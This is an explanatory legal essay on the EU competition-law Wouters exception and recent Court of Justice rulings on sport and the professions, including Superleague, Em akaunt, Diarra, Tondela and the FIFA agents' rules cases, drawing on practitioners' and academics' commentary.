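The Court set out the order of analysis in paragraphs 183 to 187 of *Superleague*. Paragraphs 111 to 113 of the *ISU* judgment and paragraph 115 of *Royal Antwerp* contain the same limit on the exception. A court now proceeds as follows.

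1. It asks whether the conduct restricts competition by object, and considers its content, its legal and economic context and its objective aims.
2. If the conduct does restrict competition by object, the Wouters exception is not available. Only the Article 101(3) exemption can save it, and the Court of Justice described the conditions of that exemption as more stringent.
3. If it does not, the court examines its actual and potential effects.
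4. If those effects restrict competition, the party that relies on the exception may show that the conduct is a necessary and proportionate means to a legitimate objective.

Paragraph 186 gives two short reasons for this order. Legitimate objectives are not decisive when a court applies Article 101(1), and Articles 101 and 102 need a consistent interpretation. The first reason explains why a good purpose does not prevent a finding that an agreement has an anticompetitive object, but not why the purpose cannot excuse the agreement afterwards. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the second reason, which supports it only if the same limit already existed under Article 102.

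Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position and can apply to a single powerful firm that has made no agreement with anyone. The Court accepted that the Wouters exception can apply under Article 102 too. Van Rompuy welcomes this and notes that the Commission had taken the same view in a 2007 policy paper on sport, and that the German competition authority had later used the Wouters test to examine the International Olympic Committee's limits on advertising by athletes.

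In paragraph 185 of *Superleague*, the Court said that the exception does not protect conduct that "by its very nature infringes Article 102". Monti finds the judgment's wording unclear, because an earlier passage applies the phrase "by their very nature" to FIFA and UEFA's penalties but not to their approval rules. In paragraph 188, however, the Court denies the exception to both the rules and the penalties, which removes most of the doubt. A dominant firm can still plead objective justification by showing that its conduct is objectively necessary, or that gains in efficiency outweigh the harm and benefit consumers. The Court added that discretionary approval rules like those of FIFA and UEFA cannot count as objectively necessary.

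### Did the Court change the law?

The Court presented the limit as one it had already set. For Article 102, it called the limit "already implicitly but necessarily apparent" from *MOTOE* (2008), a Greek case about permission to hold motorcycle races. For Article 101, it cited passages from *OTOC* (2013), on compulsory training for Portuguese accountants; *API* (2014), on minimum prices for Italian road haulage; and *CHEZ Elektro* (2017), on minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers.

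These precedents give the Court little support. Van Rompuy, who represented the complainants in the Commission's case against the ISU, notes that *MOTOE* does not mention the exception. The Court had never applied the exception to conduct by a single firm, so its silence in *MOTOE* does not show that it had ruled out doing so. *API* and *CHEZ Elektro* support the opposite view, since in both the Court said that a decision with "the object or effect of restricting competition" might still fall outside the prohibition under the *Wouters* test.

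*OTOC* also fits poorly with the Court's position. The accountants' association regulated the market for training and reserved part of it for itself, which Monti thinks looked very much like a restriction by object. Yet the Court considered whether the need for good training could justify the rules. It rejected that defence because less restrictive means were available, and did not hold that the association was barred from raising it.

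The best earlier support comes from *Lupin*, a General Court judgment about a patent settlement. The court refused to apply the exception because the settlement's aim was to exclude a competitor from the market. But as Van Rompuy explains, the court took this reasoning from the separate doctrine of commercial ancillary restraints.

Ibáñez Colomo, on Chillin'Competition, argues that the 2023 judgments still followed from the earlier ones. In his view, labels such as "price-fixing" do not settle whether an agreement has an anticompetitive object. In *Tournier*, for instance, copyright societies necessarily set common prices for their members' music, but the Court held that their contracts with users restricted competition only if they went beyond what was necessary to protect the members' rights. On this view, closing the exception to restrictions by object does not affect agreements that are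 necessary for a legitimate aim.

*Wouters* supports him in part, because it is compatible with the limit but does not establish it. Its test refers only to restrictive *effects*, and the Court never said that a restriction by object could escape in the same way. But under the present order of analysis, the Court would have had to reject the advocates' claim of an anticompetitive object before considering the Bar's reasons, and it did not do so. Weatherill explains on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog why this did not matter in 2002. A rule that passed the test was not a restriction within the meaning of Article 101(1), so nobody needed to classify it as a restriction by object or by effect.

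Ibáñez Colomo's account also fits poorly with the order of analysis that the Court adopted. If necessity shows that an agreement has no anticompetitive object, a court has to examine necessity before it can identify the object. Monti shares much of this logic, since he regards the public interest as part of the context in which a court classifies an agreement. But he concludes that the Court got the order backwards, and calls its position "illogical". The text of *Superleague* favours Monti's reading, because under it courts may turn to the exception "only if" they have first found no anticompetitive object.

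The better view is therefore that the Court changed the law in December 2023, even though no earlier judgment had clearly used the exception to permit a restriction by object. Weatherill sees possible reasons for the change. He suspects that some judges had come to regard the exception as an unprincipled and unpredictable way around competition law. He also points to a parallel in free-movement law, where a state cannot rely on the wider public-interest grounds of *Cassis de Dijon* to defend a discriminatory measure. Monti suggests that the Court distrusted self-regulation and doubted that a proportionality test could control its abuse. Weatherill cannot explain why the Court did not admit the change.

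Van Rompuy considers the change unnecessary. He would have treated an apparently anticompetitive object as one factor in the proportionality assessment, as the Commission did in its ISU decision. He also asks whether the Court has made the exception obsolete in practice, because uncertainty about what counts as a restriction by object might push parties towards Article 101(3) in every case. The exception has not become obsolete so far, since the Court still treated it as available in principle in ROGON.

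### Professional fees and football transfers

The new limit soon affected a case about minimum lawyers' fees, which the old test might have allowed. *Em akaunt BG* (2024), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from an insurance claim for a stolen car. The owner, a Bulgarian company, won part of its claim and asked the insurer to pay its lawyer's fee of 1,070 leva, about €547. The Sofia District Court thought this excessive and reduced it to 943 leva, about €482. The company objected that this was below the minimum set by the Supreme Council of the Legal Profession, a lawyers' body. Under Bulgarian law, courts could not order the losing party to pay less than that minimum.

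The Sofia court had already referred the same scheme to the Court of Justice, in *CHEZ Elektro*, and the Court had told it to assess whether the minimum fees were necessary for a legitimate objective. The Sofia court concluded that they were, reasoning that the fees gave lawyers enough income to live decently, offer good services and continue their professional development, and were proportionate to that aim. Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation was less convinced, because a minimum fee does not by itself stop a lawyer from doing mediocre work.

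In January 2024 the Court of Justice made that disagreement irrelevant. It treated the minimum fees as price-fixing between competitors and therefore as a restriction by object, which legitimate objectives could not justify "in any event". The Court said it had mentioned the exception in *CHEZ Elektro* only in case the fees turned out to restrict competition by effect. Weatherill, on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, calls this a "shameless re-writing" of the earlier judgment, and the Sofia court had evidently not read it that way either.

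*Em akaunt* is also the hardest case for Ibáñez Colomo's view. When a reader of Chillin'Competition raised it, he replied that the parties must substantiate a legitimate aim, not merely claim one. But the Sofia court had accepted the aim and found the fees proportionate. The Court of Justice held that neither finding could make a difference once the fees counted as a restriction by object, and it did not send the case back for better evidence on either point.

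Free-movement law is again more permissive. In *Cipolla* (2006), the Court accepted that public-interest objectives could in principle justify minimum fees for Italian lawyers. A state may therefore be able to justify imposing fees that lawyers could not justify setting themselves, at least under the Wouters exception.

A week before *Em akaunt*, the Court had reached a similar result in *Lietuvos notarų rūmai*, about a decision of Lithuania's notaries on how to calculate their fees. The notaries argued that a standard method ensured equal treatment, filled a gap in the regulations, protected them from unjustified liability and avoided discouraging people from mortgaging property that had not been valued. The Court strongly suggested that the decision was price-fixing by object, but left the classification to the Lithuanian court. If that court agreed, none of these objectives could support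 the exception. As Weatherill observes, the lawyers and notaries stood to gain directly from the prices they set, whereas a federation that regulates other people's prices may not.

In October 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on FIFA's transfer rules in *Diarra* (2024). After Lassana Diarra, a French midfielder, fell out with his club, Lokomotiv Moscow, FIFA ordered him to pay it €10.5 million in compensation. Under the transfer rules, a club that hired a player who had ended his contract without just cause shared liability for the compensation and could be banned from registering players. A Belgian club was interested in Diarra but wanted assurances that it would not be liable, and he lost the chance of a job. The Court held that the rules restricted competition by object, because they severely limited clubs' freedom to compete for players under contract and resembled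 an agreement not to poach one another's staff. FIFA's aim of keeping contracts stable therefore could not bring the rules within the Wouters exception.

FIFA would probably have lost under the old test too. The Court also examined the same rules under free-movement law, where a legitimate objective can still justify a restriction, and found that they appeared to go further than necessary in several respects. In *Superleague*, it also held that the arbitrary approval rules were an unjustified restriction on the freedom to provide services. The new limit most clearly affected the outcome in *Em akaunt*, because a national court had already found the restriction in that case necessary and proportionate.

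## When an agreement restricts competition by object

The Wouters exception does not cover restrictions by object, so it matters a good deal how a court identifies one. In *Tondela*, on 30 April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out the full test and applied it to a difficult case. Portuguese football clubs had agreed with one another not to hire certain players, which looks like a cartel, but they said they did so to keep an interrupted season fair.

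### Content, context and aims

The Court of Justice interprets the concept of a restriction by object strictly, so a court that doubts whether an agreement qualifies should analyse its effects. To classify an agreement, a court examines its content, economic and legal context, and objective aims.

The content is what the parties agreed to do. The court compares it with forms of coordination already known to be harmful, including the examples in Article 101(1), such as fixing prices, limiting production and sharing markets or sources of supply. If the agreement can create conditions of competition that differ from those normal in the market, that suggests a restriction by object. Bakers, for example, normally set their prices without knowing what other bakers will charge next month, and an agreed price list removes that uncertainty.

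The context includes the nature of the goods or services, the structure of the market and how it actually works. The court does not have to examine the agreement's effects at this stage, whether good or bad, but it is hard to study how a market works without forming a view of what the agreement does to it. Competition Bulletin's *Tondela* (2026) notes that the Court described context the same way in *Allianz Hungária*, a judgment critics accused of blurring the line between object and effect. The article predicts, probably rightly, that the object test will become more detailed and closer to an analysis of effects.

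A court can infer an agreement's objective aims from its terms and context, whatever the parties' motives were. If hotels agree on minimum room rates to save their employees' jobs, the objective aim of the agreement is still to keep rates up.

A court must give precise reasons for finding an anticompetitive object, and under *Tondela* its reasons must be equally precise if it relies on the context to find that there is none.

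### Classic cartels and other conduct

How closely a court must examine an agreement's context depends on the type of conduct, and the Court of Justice distinguishes two tiers. The upper tier covers classic cartels, in which competitors fix prices, limit capacity or share out markets or customers. These tend to raise prices or reduce output, so the court may limit its analysis of the context to what is strictly necessary. If cement makers fixed prices, for example, the court might only need to check that they could really compete with one another.

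The lower tier covers other conduct that can have an anticompetitive object but is not necessarily as harmful. The Court's examples are agreements between competitors that exclude rivals from the market, and some decisions by associations of undertakings. A court must examine the context of such conduct in depth, including any relevant regulation and institutions, and the conduct must have a "manifest anticompetitive rationale".

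Commentators have criticised this division. Giorgio Monti, in Wolters Kluwer's *The Tondela Judgment*, points out that in one paragraph the Court put excluding competitors in the lower tier, and a few paragraphs later it put excluding *potential* competitors in the upper tier. He would prefer a sliding scale, on which a court needs more evidence about the context when the harm is less obvious. *Tondela Ruling* (2026), a post on the Spanish commercial-law blog Derecho Mercantil España, argues that Article 101(1) contains no such tiers, and that boycotts belong with cartels because cartels use them to punish outsiders. For difficult cases, it suggests asking whether the agreement gives the competitors market power they did not have before.

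A sliding scale would describe the Court's practice better than two categories do. The Court accepted that context can rule out an anticompetitive object in either category, so classifying an agreement as a classic cartel shortens the examination but does not settle its result.

### The clubs' pact of April 2020

On 12 March 2020, with ten rounds left in each of the top two divisions, the Portuguese league suspended the 2019/2020 season indefinitely. The season was due to end on 30 June, and the competition lawyer Friedrich Preetz reports in Wolters Kluwer's *No-Poach Agreements and the “by object” v “by effect” Clásico* that about a third of the players' contracts were due to expire that day. The clubs also feared they would soon be unable to pay wages. Unpaid players might then leave and sign for richer clubs.

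The league began talks with the players' union on 21 March. By 7 April the union had accepted that expiring contracts should run until the last match of the season, but the two sides had not agreed on pay cuts. The same day, the First Division clubs agreed by videoconference that none of them would hire a player who unilaterally ended his contract because of difficulties caused by the pandemic, or because of an exceptional decision such as extending the season. Most Second Division clubs joined the pact the next day.

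The Portuguese Competition Authority suspended the pact with an interim measure on 26 May, and the league and the clubs accepted the measure a week later. In April 2022 the authority found that the pact restricted competition by object. According to Ashurst's *Moving the goalposts*, the authority fined the clubs and the league about €11.3 million. They appealed to Portugal's specialised competition court, which considered that such agreements are normally restrictions by object but doubted that this one was.

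### Why the pact looked like a cartel

Article 101 protects competition between buyers as well as between sellers, and football clubs buy players' work. Each club in the pact gave up its freedom to decide whether to hire the players concerned. The Court of Justice called this a "manifest restriction", because the ability to recruit another club's players is essential to competition in top-level sport.

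It compared such no-poach agreements to the sharing of sources of supply, which Article 101(1) expressly lists. Through these agreements, employers divide up workers much as manufacturers might divide up suppliers, and workers may not end up where they are most useful. A player who cannot join another club also has less bargaining power with his own. The pact could therefore hold down wages without mentioning them. This was a realistic concern in April 2020, since the clubs wanted pay cuts that the union had not accepted. Ashurst reports that the European Commission argued that the clubs had tried to use market power over their employees in a crisis.

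The comparison with supply-sharing fits some no-poach agreements better than others. Preetz distinguishes a promise not to hire a rival's employees from a promise not to approach them. Under the second, employees can still apply for jobs with rivals, and so can still threaten to leave. Monti asks what would happen if two of the hundreds of law firms in Brussels agreed not to hire each other's secretaries, who have plenty of other employers to choose from. The Court did not discuss such cases. In Portugal, nearly every club in the top two divisions had joined the agreement, so a player who wanted to stay at that level in the country had almost no other club to join.

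The Court also did not say which tier the pact belonged to. According to Competition Bulletin, it apparently fell among the most harmful agreements, but a detailed examination of the context could still save it. The comparison with supply-sharing supports that reading. Clifford Chance's *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a ‘By-Object’ Restriction?* (2026) places the pact in the lower tier, which would explain why the Court spent 22 paragraphs on the context. Other parties would be safer assuming that a court will look at their context only briefly unless they can show that it is unusual.

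### Why the national court may still find otherwise

The Court held that the content of an agreement is never enough on its own, and went on to consider football and the pandemic.

Football clubs are rivals that need one another. Their income from tickets and sponsors depends partly on taking part in a league, and a league needs enough clubs and some equality of opportunity between them. Sports associations may therefore adopt common rules, including rules that keep squads fairly stable during a season. But the Court did not treat the pact as a rule of this kind, because the clubs had made it themselves and businesses are supposed to decide their conduct independently. It then added that the league's president had been present and that the league may have endorsed the pact, which the Portuguese court should check. Monti reasonably asks why this matters to the question of object, and the Court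 gave no answer. (Endorsement also bears on who may invoke the Wouters exception, which is a separate question.)

The pandemic was relevant because it changed how clubs competed. When they made the pact, nobody knew whether the season would resume or when it would end. Players who had ended their contracts, or whose contracts ran out on 30 June, could have joined other clubs before the remaining matches, and the clubs they left might have had no money to replace them. White & Case's *Offside on hiring* explains that transfer windows normally prevent such moves late in a season, but that this season would run past them. It also describes the pact as fairly mild, since it ended with the season and players could still move abroad. But the clubs' announcement did not mention an end date, so the Portuguese court may want evidence of one.

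The European Competition Network, which links the Commission and the national competition authorities, had recognised in a joint statement that the crisis might call for cooperation (Emiliou, 2025, *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 15 May 2025*). The Court nevertheless held that an event like the pandemic does not in itself justify an exception to Article 101(1), in sport or elsewhere. The parties have to show how the event altered competition in their market.

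### Aims that favour competition and aims that are neutral

The Court then considered the pact's objective aims. One was plainly anticompetitive, since the clubs had agreed not to compete for these players. The Portuguese court had also identified a procompetitive aim, which was to keep squads stable so that the season could resume fairly. The Court of Justice held that the Portuguese court could validly find both aims.

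The second aim matters because a league table compares results from different parts of the season, and the comparison loses much of its value if the teams change too much mid-season. With ten rounds to go, a rich club that signed a struggling rival's best striker would both strengthen itself and weaken the rival. On this view, the clubs restricted how they competed for players in order to protect the sporting competition.

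In paragraph 87, the Court responded to submissions on this point from the Competition Authority and the Commission. It called the situation "fundamentally different" from one in which an agreement has an anticompetitive aim together with other aims that are legitimate but neutral for competition. An aim can therefore count against a finding that an agreement restricts competition by object only if achieving it makes competition work better, however important it is to society. Competition Bulletin reads the paragraph a little more cautiously, as a hint that neutral aims are irrelevant or at least less relevant.

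An aim that favours competition does not decide the case either. The national court has to weigh it together with the agreement's content, context and anticompetitive aim.

Two invented examples show the difference between an agreement that restricts competition by object and one that does not. Suppose that five architecture firms reach the final of a public design contest and agree not to hire one another's designers until the jury has decided. They restrict competition for designers, but they also protect the contest. Without the agreement, the richest firm could weaken a better entry by hiring a rival's lead designer a week before the deadline. Protecting the contest favours competition, and the agreement's terms fit that aim because they cover only the finalists and expire when the contest ends. If the firms instead promised never to hire one another's designers, the aim of protecting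 the contest would no longer account for the promise.

Now suppose that all the supermarket chains in a country agree to stop selling energy drinks to children, in order to protect the children's health. Many people would consider this a better cause than a football season, but it does not make supermarkets compete better on price, range or quality, so the aim is neutral. The chains should not succeed by arguing that the agreement makes competition fairer because no chain loses customers by behaving responsibly. The agreement protects them from losing customers by removing competition from any rival that would have kept selling the drinks. Unlike a football club, which cannot play a season without comparable opponents, a supermarket can also trade well while its rivals make different choices.

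A court would still have to examine the content and context of the supermarkets' agreement before finding that it restricts competition by object. But the supermarkets could not rely on their health aim at that stage. AI developers who agreed to hold back dangerous models would face the same difficulty if public safety were their only aim.

A Lithuanian case may test the line. The Supreme Administrative Court has asked the Court of Justice about an agreement between the country's basketball league and its clubs. On 13 March 2020 they ended their season early because of the pandemic and, according to the Lithuanian competition authority, agreed at the same meeting not to pay the players for the rest of it. The clubs can hardly argue that they were protecting the fairness of the remaining matches, because they had cancelled them. They might say they were saving clubs from insolvency so that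 the league could continue the next year. That aim has some connection with competition, but a weaker one than in *Tondela*, and an agreement not to pay wages is close to price-fixing.

### How firm is the line?

Monti sees no difference between the aim of stable squads, which the Court treated as favourable to competition, and the aim of regular sporting competitions, which it accepted later in the same judgment as a legitimate objective under the Wouters exception. The two do overlap almost completely. The Court did not necessarily contradict itself, because an aim can serve both competition and the public interest, and at the object stage a court considers only what it does for competition. But the overlap gives parties a strong incentive to present public-interest aims as favourable to competition, and the Court offered little guidance on how to recognise this.

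It is also debatable whether fairness on the pitch is the kind of competition that Article 101 protects. Derecho Mercantil España regards "competitive balance" as an idea of little value, taken by Europe from North American leagues, and Monti writes that three clubs have won all but two Portuguese championships since 1936. These points weaken any claim that the pact kept the league balanced in the long run. They are less effective against the narrower argument that clubs should not be able to buy their rivals' players in the last weeks of a season, which can make sense even if the same few clubs keep winning the league.

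The wording of the pact creates a more specific problem for the clubs. The Court described stable squads as a reason to forbid players to end their contracts during the season, except for valid causes such as unpaid wages. The pact contained no such exception. It applied to players who left because of difficulties caused by the pandemic, and Preetz writes that the clubs intended it to deter even terminations for just cause. A player whose club had stopped paying him could apparently not join another Portuguese club in the two divisions. The Court also counted preventing moves by players whose contracts were due to expire among the pact's favourable aims. Yet the announcement referred only to players who ended their contracts themselves, and the union had already agreed to extend contracts that were about to expire. The Portuguese court could therefore conclude that the favourable aim explains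 only part of the pact.

Businesses outside sport will find it harder to identify such an aim. In *After the whistle for no-poach agreements*, Hogan Lovells expects few equivalents to sports teams' need for stable squads, and notes that an employer's wish to avoid the cost of losing staff will not be enough.

### Did the Court approve "benign cartels"?

On the day of the judgment, Derecho Mercantil España summed it up as a ban on cartels unless they are benign. The post argues that the Court identified a cartel and then allowed the context to legitimise it, much as governments may rescue companies with state aid in a crisis so that the market can return to normal. The post is not entirely consistent, since it says at one point that benign cartels fall outside Article 101(1) and at another that Article 101(3) should be used to exempt them.

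Clifford Chance answers that the Court applied the usual test and created no "emergency exception". Under that test, an agreement that resembles a known type of restriction by object may, in its particular context, not be harmful enough to count as one. The formal ruling supports this answer, because it starts from a finding of object and requires specific reasons for departing from it. In practice, those who defend the pact bear the burden of persuasion. In *The Object Identity*, an article about earlier judgments, Monti (2024) described a finding of object as a rebuttable presumption that the conduct is anticompetitive, and thought it sensible to require an explanation from the party best able to give one.

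An agreement is not a restriction by object if its aim and context cast enough doubt on the harm. If they do not, only the Article 101(3) exemption is available. Some summaries have made the ruling sound more generous than this. According to DeBandt's *CD Tondela (C-133/24)*, a restriction by object may be compatible with Article 101 if it also pursues an aim that favours competition, but the Court did not hold this.

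A more serious criticism is that the Court weighed the benefits at the wrong stage. Preetz, writing about the Advocate General's opinion before the judgment, objected that it offset harm to players in the labour market against benefits in the market for football matches. He thought this fit badly with Article 101, which has a separate paragraph for benefits. Monti had already warned that letting defendants use pro-competitive effects to cast doubt on an anticompetitive object confuses the proof of an infringement with the efficiency defence. Under Article 101(3), the clubs would have to prove that the pact was indispensable and that consumers received a fair share of the benefit. At the object stage, they need only raise enough doubt about whether the pact is harmful. Monti notes that the Court did not say whether it matters at this stage that a less restrictive measure would have worked.

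This criticism is largely persuasive, because the Court let the clubs use a benefit in one market to cast doubt on harm in another without having to meet the conditions that Article 101(3) attaches to benefits. But the Court limited the argument to benefits for competition, which keeps most public-interest arguments out of the object test. It also required a close connection with how the particular market works.

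Ashurst thinks the judgment suggests that the Portuguese court is unlikely to find a restriction by object, while Hogan Lovells sees the Court of Justice leaning towards such a finding. If the clubs avoid that finding, the authority will have to prove anticompetitive effects, which Monti considers hard once a court has found that a pact also favours competition. He doubts that many other defendants will avoid a finding of restriction by object. Competition Bulletin adds that a closer look at context could also hurt defendants, by revealing an anticompetitive object in agreements that seem harmless on paper.

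## Objective, necessity and proportionality: what has passed and what has failed

Once a court has classified a restriction as one by effect, the party defending it can argue that the public interest requires it. In paragraph 98 of *Tondela*, the Court of Justice set out four conditions that the party must prove, and it repeated them in paragraph 38 of *ROGON*, the case about German football's rules on agents.

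1. The restriction pursues a legitimate objective in the public interest that is not itself anticompetitive.
2. It is suitable, meaning that it can achieve that objective.
3. It is necessary, meaning that no other measure would be as effective and restrict competition less.
4. Its effects on competition are not out of proportion to the objective. In particular, it does not eliminate all competition on the relevant market.

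The necessity condition requires a milder measure only if that measure would work as well. For example, a ski federation that bans a dangerous binding does not have to use a warning label instead if the label would prevent fewer injuries.

The condition is harder to meet because the defending party bears the burden of proof. It needs convincing arguments and evidence on every point, and here it has to show that no alternative would work as well. In practice, its opponent will name an alternative, and the defending party will have to show that this alternative would work less well. If *Meca-Medina* is a guide, a court will judge this by what people knew when the association applied the rule.

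### Which rules a court tests together

In ROGON, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether it had to test every provision of an association's rules, and whether it mattered how close each one was to the sporting activity. The Court of Justice answered that a court should test together the provisions that pursue a distinct objective or produce a distinct effect. It should not test provisions separately if they are inseparable or one is ancillary to another. How close a provision is to the sporting activity is not decisive.

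In the German rules, for example, the duty to register agents and the penalties for ignoring it probably belong together, since the duty would have little effect without the penalties. The ban on commissions for the transfer of minors has its own purpose, so the federation would have to defend it separately.

A week later, on 16 July 2026, the Court used this approach in *RRC Sports*, which concerned the worldwide rules on agents that FIFA adopted in December 2022. The rules cap agents' fees, limit how many parties an agent may represent in one transfer, restrict approaches to other agents' clients, and require a FIFA licence and extensive disclosure. An agent and his company challenged 13 provisions before the Regional Court in Mainz, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. According to Latham & Watkins' *The CJEU's Next Wave on Sports and Competition* (2026), the Court sorted the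 provisions into five groups: representation, fees, licences, approaches and disclosure.

The Court treated one of the fee rules as a "distinct rule". Under this rule, an agent could lose the unpaid instalments of a commission if the player changed clubs again, even if the agent no longer represented the player and had no part in the second move. Withers' *The FIFA Football Agent Regulations under scrutiny by the Court of Justice* (2026) explains that the Advocate General had assessed all the fee rules together by their effects. In Withers' reading, the Court classified this one as a restriction by object because the loss was arbitrary. Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem* likewise reports that the Court found two of FIFA's rules directly incompatible with the ban on cartels. Latham & Watkins, however, think the Court left the final classification to the court in Mainz.

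How rules are grouped can therefore determine whether a rule is assessed under the exception at all. The forfeiture rule had little to support it on its own, but as part of the fee group it might have benefited from the arguments for the fee cap.

### A public objective, and not a purely economic one

Few rules fail for lack of a legitimate objective, but *RRC Sports* showed that some objectives do not qualify. White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU* (2026) reports that the Court excluded purely economic objectives, such as correcting information asymmetries or making agents' pay more transparent. Skadden's *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations' Governance* (2026) adds remedying market anomalies to these. The Court did accept the aims of holding agents to basic standards of competence and ethics, protecting clients (especially players new to the transfer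 market) from misconduct, and keeping squads together during a season.

The same rule can fall into either group, depending on the aim given for it. A 17-year-old footballer who does not know what a fair commission is faces an information asymmetry. If FIFA says that its rule protects young players from exploitation, the aim is legitimate, but if it says that the same rule corrects a failure in the market for agents' services, the aim is economic and does not count. The same goes for the older professions, so a bar association relying on the exception would do better to speak of protecting clients than of correcting a market failure.

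A rule about money can still serve a non-economic objective. On the same day as *RRC Sports*, the Court decided a free-movement case about two former Juventus directors. The Italian football federation had banned them from professional activity for 24 months after finding that the club's accounts inflated its profits with more than €60 million of artificial gains on player transfers. As White & Case explain, the Court accepted that rules on accurate accounts can protect the proper conduct of competitions, because a club's finances affect which players it can buy and field.

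A court must also check that the stated objective is the real one. Withers write that the court in Mainz has to determine whether FIFA's rules on representing several parties genuinely protect clients or merely serve economic interests. The fee cap raises the same doubt. In ROGON, the Court described agents' services as an input whose cost is likely to influence the clubs' profits. A cap on agents' fees therefore saves money for the clubs, which belong to FIFA's member associations. FIFA may still sincerely want to protect players, but the saving is a good reason to ask for evidence.

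### Whether the restriction serves the objective

Safety is a legitimate objective, but a restriction defended on safety grounds can still fail at the next step. The Court of Justice considered such a defence in *API* (2014), a case about road haulage prices in Italy.

Italy introduced free bargaining over haulage prices in 2005. From 2008, it asked a body called the Osservatorio to fix minimum operating costs, and customers with oral contracts could not pay less than these. Italy later extended the minimum to written contracts, arguing that hauliers had to be able to comply with safety standards. Eight of the Osservatorio's ten members represented associations of hauliers and their customers. Those who challenged the system included oil companies, supermarket cooperatives and the Italian competition authority.

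The safety argument had some basis, because a haulier that earns less than its costs may put off repairs or keep its drivers on the road for too long. The Court accepted that road safety can be a legitimate objective, but held that minimum costs were not a suitable way to pursue it. The Italian law referred to safety only in general terms and established no link between the minimum costs and safer roads, and a higher price does not in itself oblige a haulier to spend more on safety.

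The Court also requires a measure to pursue its objective consistently and systematically. The Italian law does badly on this point because it let the parties negotiate freely where the service covered no more than 100 kilometres a day, even though a lorry with worn brakes is also dangerous on short trips.

The minimum costs also went further than necessary. A haulier that charged less had no chance to show that it obeyed every safety rule. EU law already limited drivers' hours, required rest periods and recording equipment, and set standards for vehicles. The Court considered such rules more effective and less restrictive, since they could ensure safety without fixing prices.

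Professional bodies have similarly defended minimum fees by arguing that badly paid professionals do bad work. In *Consiglio Nazionale dei Geologi* (2013), the code of conduct for Italian geologists required their fees to reflect the dignity of the profession as well as the quality and extent of the work. The Court told the Italian court to consider whether the dignity criterion was necessary to protect clients. This would be hard to show, because quality and extent already cover most of what a client cares about.

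The Court left the same kind of question open in *CHEZ Elektro*, which concerned Bulgarian lawyers' minimum fees. In January 2024, it held in a later case that those fees restricted competition by object. Two and a half years after that, in *ROGON*, the Court cited both fee cases as examples of rules that may benefit from the exception if they meet its conditions. The citation is formally correct because one condition is that the rules have no anticompetitive object, but minimum fees set by competitors will rarely meet that condition. Haulage prices like those in *API* would probably fail it today too. The Court's reasoning about safety in *API* remains useful for restrictions by effect.

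FIFA's rule on approaching clients failed because it was inconsistent. If a player has an exclusive agreement with one agent, other agents may not approach or sign him until the agreement's last two months, but the current agent may renegotiate or renew it at any time. Under a two-year agreement, for example, other agents must wait 22 months, and if the player's agent persuades him to renew in the twentieth month, they lose the two-month window.

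FIFA said it wanted players to have a clear period in which to choose an agent. According to Latham & Watkins, the Court doubted that this was a legitimate public-interest objective. Even if the aim was legitimate, FIFA did not pursue it coherently, because the rule exempted the agents with the most to gain from an early renewal. The Court said in its press release, *The Court of Justice rules on whether FIFA's rules relating to agents* (2026), that the rule appeared "in any event" to be incompatible with the ban on cartels and gave current agents an undue advantage.

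Chaparro Yedro (2026), in *El TJUE y el Reglamento sobre Agentes de Fútbol*, attributes the finding of an anticompetitive object to the same inconsistency. That finding made the exception unavailable, so the Court did not need to consider FIFA's justification. It did so anyway, which suggests that another association's rule that restricted competition only by effect would also fail if it exempted established firms without good reason.

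### Whether a milder measure would do as well

Portugal's association of chartered accountants lost on necessity in *OTOC* (2013). It required members to earn an average of 35 training credits a year, at least 12 of them from courses that only the association could give. Other organisations could teach the rest with the association's approval. The Court accepted that training helps to guarantee the quality of accountants' services. It held, however, that the association could have achieved this without reserving courses for itself, by setting clear, transparent and reviewable criteria that gave other training bodies equal access to the market.

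One of FIFA's disclosure rules had a similar defect. FIFA may collect data about transfers to check that agents follow its rules. But it also planned to give clubs, players and other agents access to the details of every transaction involving an agent, including the fee. As Chaparro Yedro points out, this would let agents see what their competitors earn. The Court considered that anonymised data could be enough, and White & Case report that it excluded the rule from the exception for that reason.

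The Court viewed the rules on representing several parties more favourably, regarding them as suitable because they reduce conflicts of interest. An agent who acts for both the player and the selling club has such a conflict, because the club wants a high transfer fee and the player may prefer that the buyer spend the money on wages. Withers suggests that the court in Mainz will still need to check whether disclosure or informed consent would protect clients adequately. FIFA already allows an agent to act for both the player and the buying club if both expressly consent, so its opponents can ask why consent is not enough in other cases.

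### The fee cap

The cap on agents' fees was the most disputed part of FIFA's rules, and the Court left the decision on it to the court in Mainz. The cap is a percentage of the player's pay or of the transfer fee. It is not a restriction by object, because it rises with the value of the deal and still lets agents compete on price and quality.

Chaparro Yedro explains that the Court thought the cap suitable because it can stop agents from pursuing interests contrary to those of their clients. For example, two clubs might offer a player similar contracts, but one would pay his agent €2 million and the other €200,000. The agent would have a strong reason to recommend the first club, even if the player would have a better career at the second. A cap linked to the player's pay would bring the two payments closer. It would not remove every conflict, since an agent would still earn more from a larger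 deal.

Necessity is harder to judge. Instead of capping agents' fees, FIFA could require agents to tell their clients exactly what fee each club has offered the agent. An experienced international with his own lawyer could then discount the agent's advice, but a teenager might not. The court in Mainz will need evidence about how players choose, and it might find that a cap is necessary for young players but excessive for established ones.

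Courts and tribunals had already disagreed about the cap. A Football Association tribunal in England found in November 2023 that it was a restriction by both object and effect, and a Madrid court granted interim measures against it the same month, according to Latham & Watkins. In Germany, the Dortmund Regional Court blocked FIFA's rules in May 2023 with an injunction that a higher court upheld in March 2024. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, however, regarded the cap as a restriction by effect and held that it met the *Wouters* conditions, according to White & Case. *RRC Sports* undermines the English tribunal's finding on object but does not settle whether the cap is necessary.

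FIFA welcomed the judgment and said the Court had confirmed that rules such as the fee cap "can be justified". That is accurate, but FIFA still has to justify them. Withers notes that several of the contested rules remain suspended worldwide and that the decision in Mainz will not bind courts in other Member States, which could reach different results on different evidence. FIFA intends to review the rules with agents' representatives before its new transfer system starts in January 2027.

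A cap that satisfies the exception under Article 101 could still be an abuse of a dominant position under Article 102. According to White & Case, the Court's test is whether a reasonably capable federation in FIFA's place would have adopted rules that worked as well and harmed agents significantly less. If so, FIFA may have exploited its power over them. This test is close to the necessity condition, so FIFA would need much the same evidence for both.

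### How much competition survives

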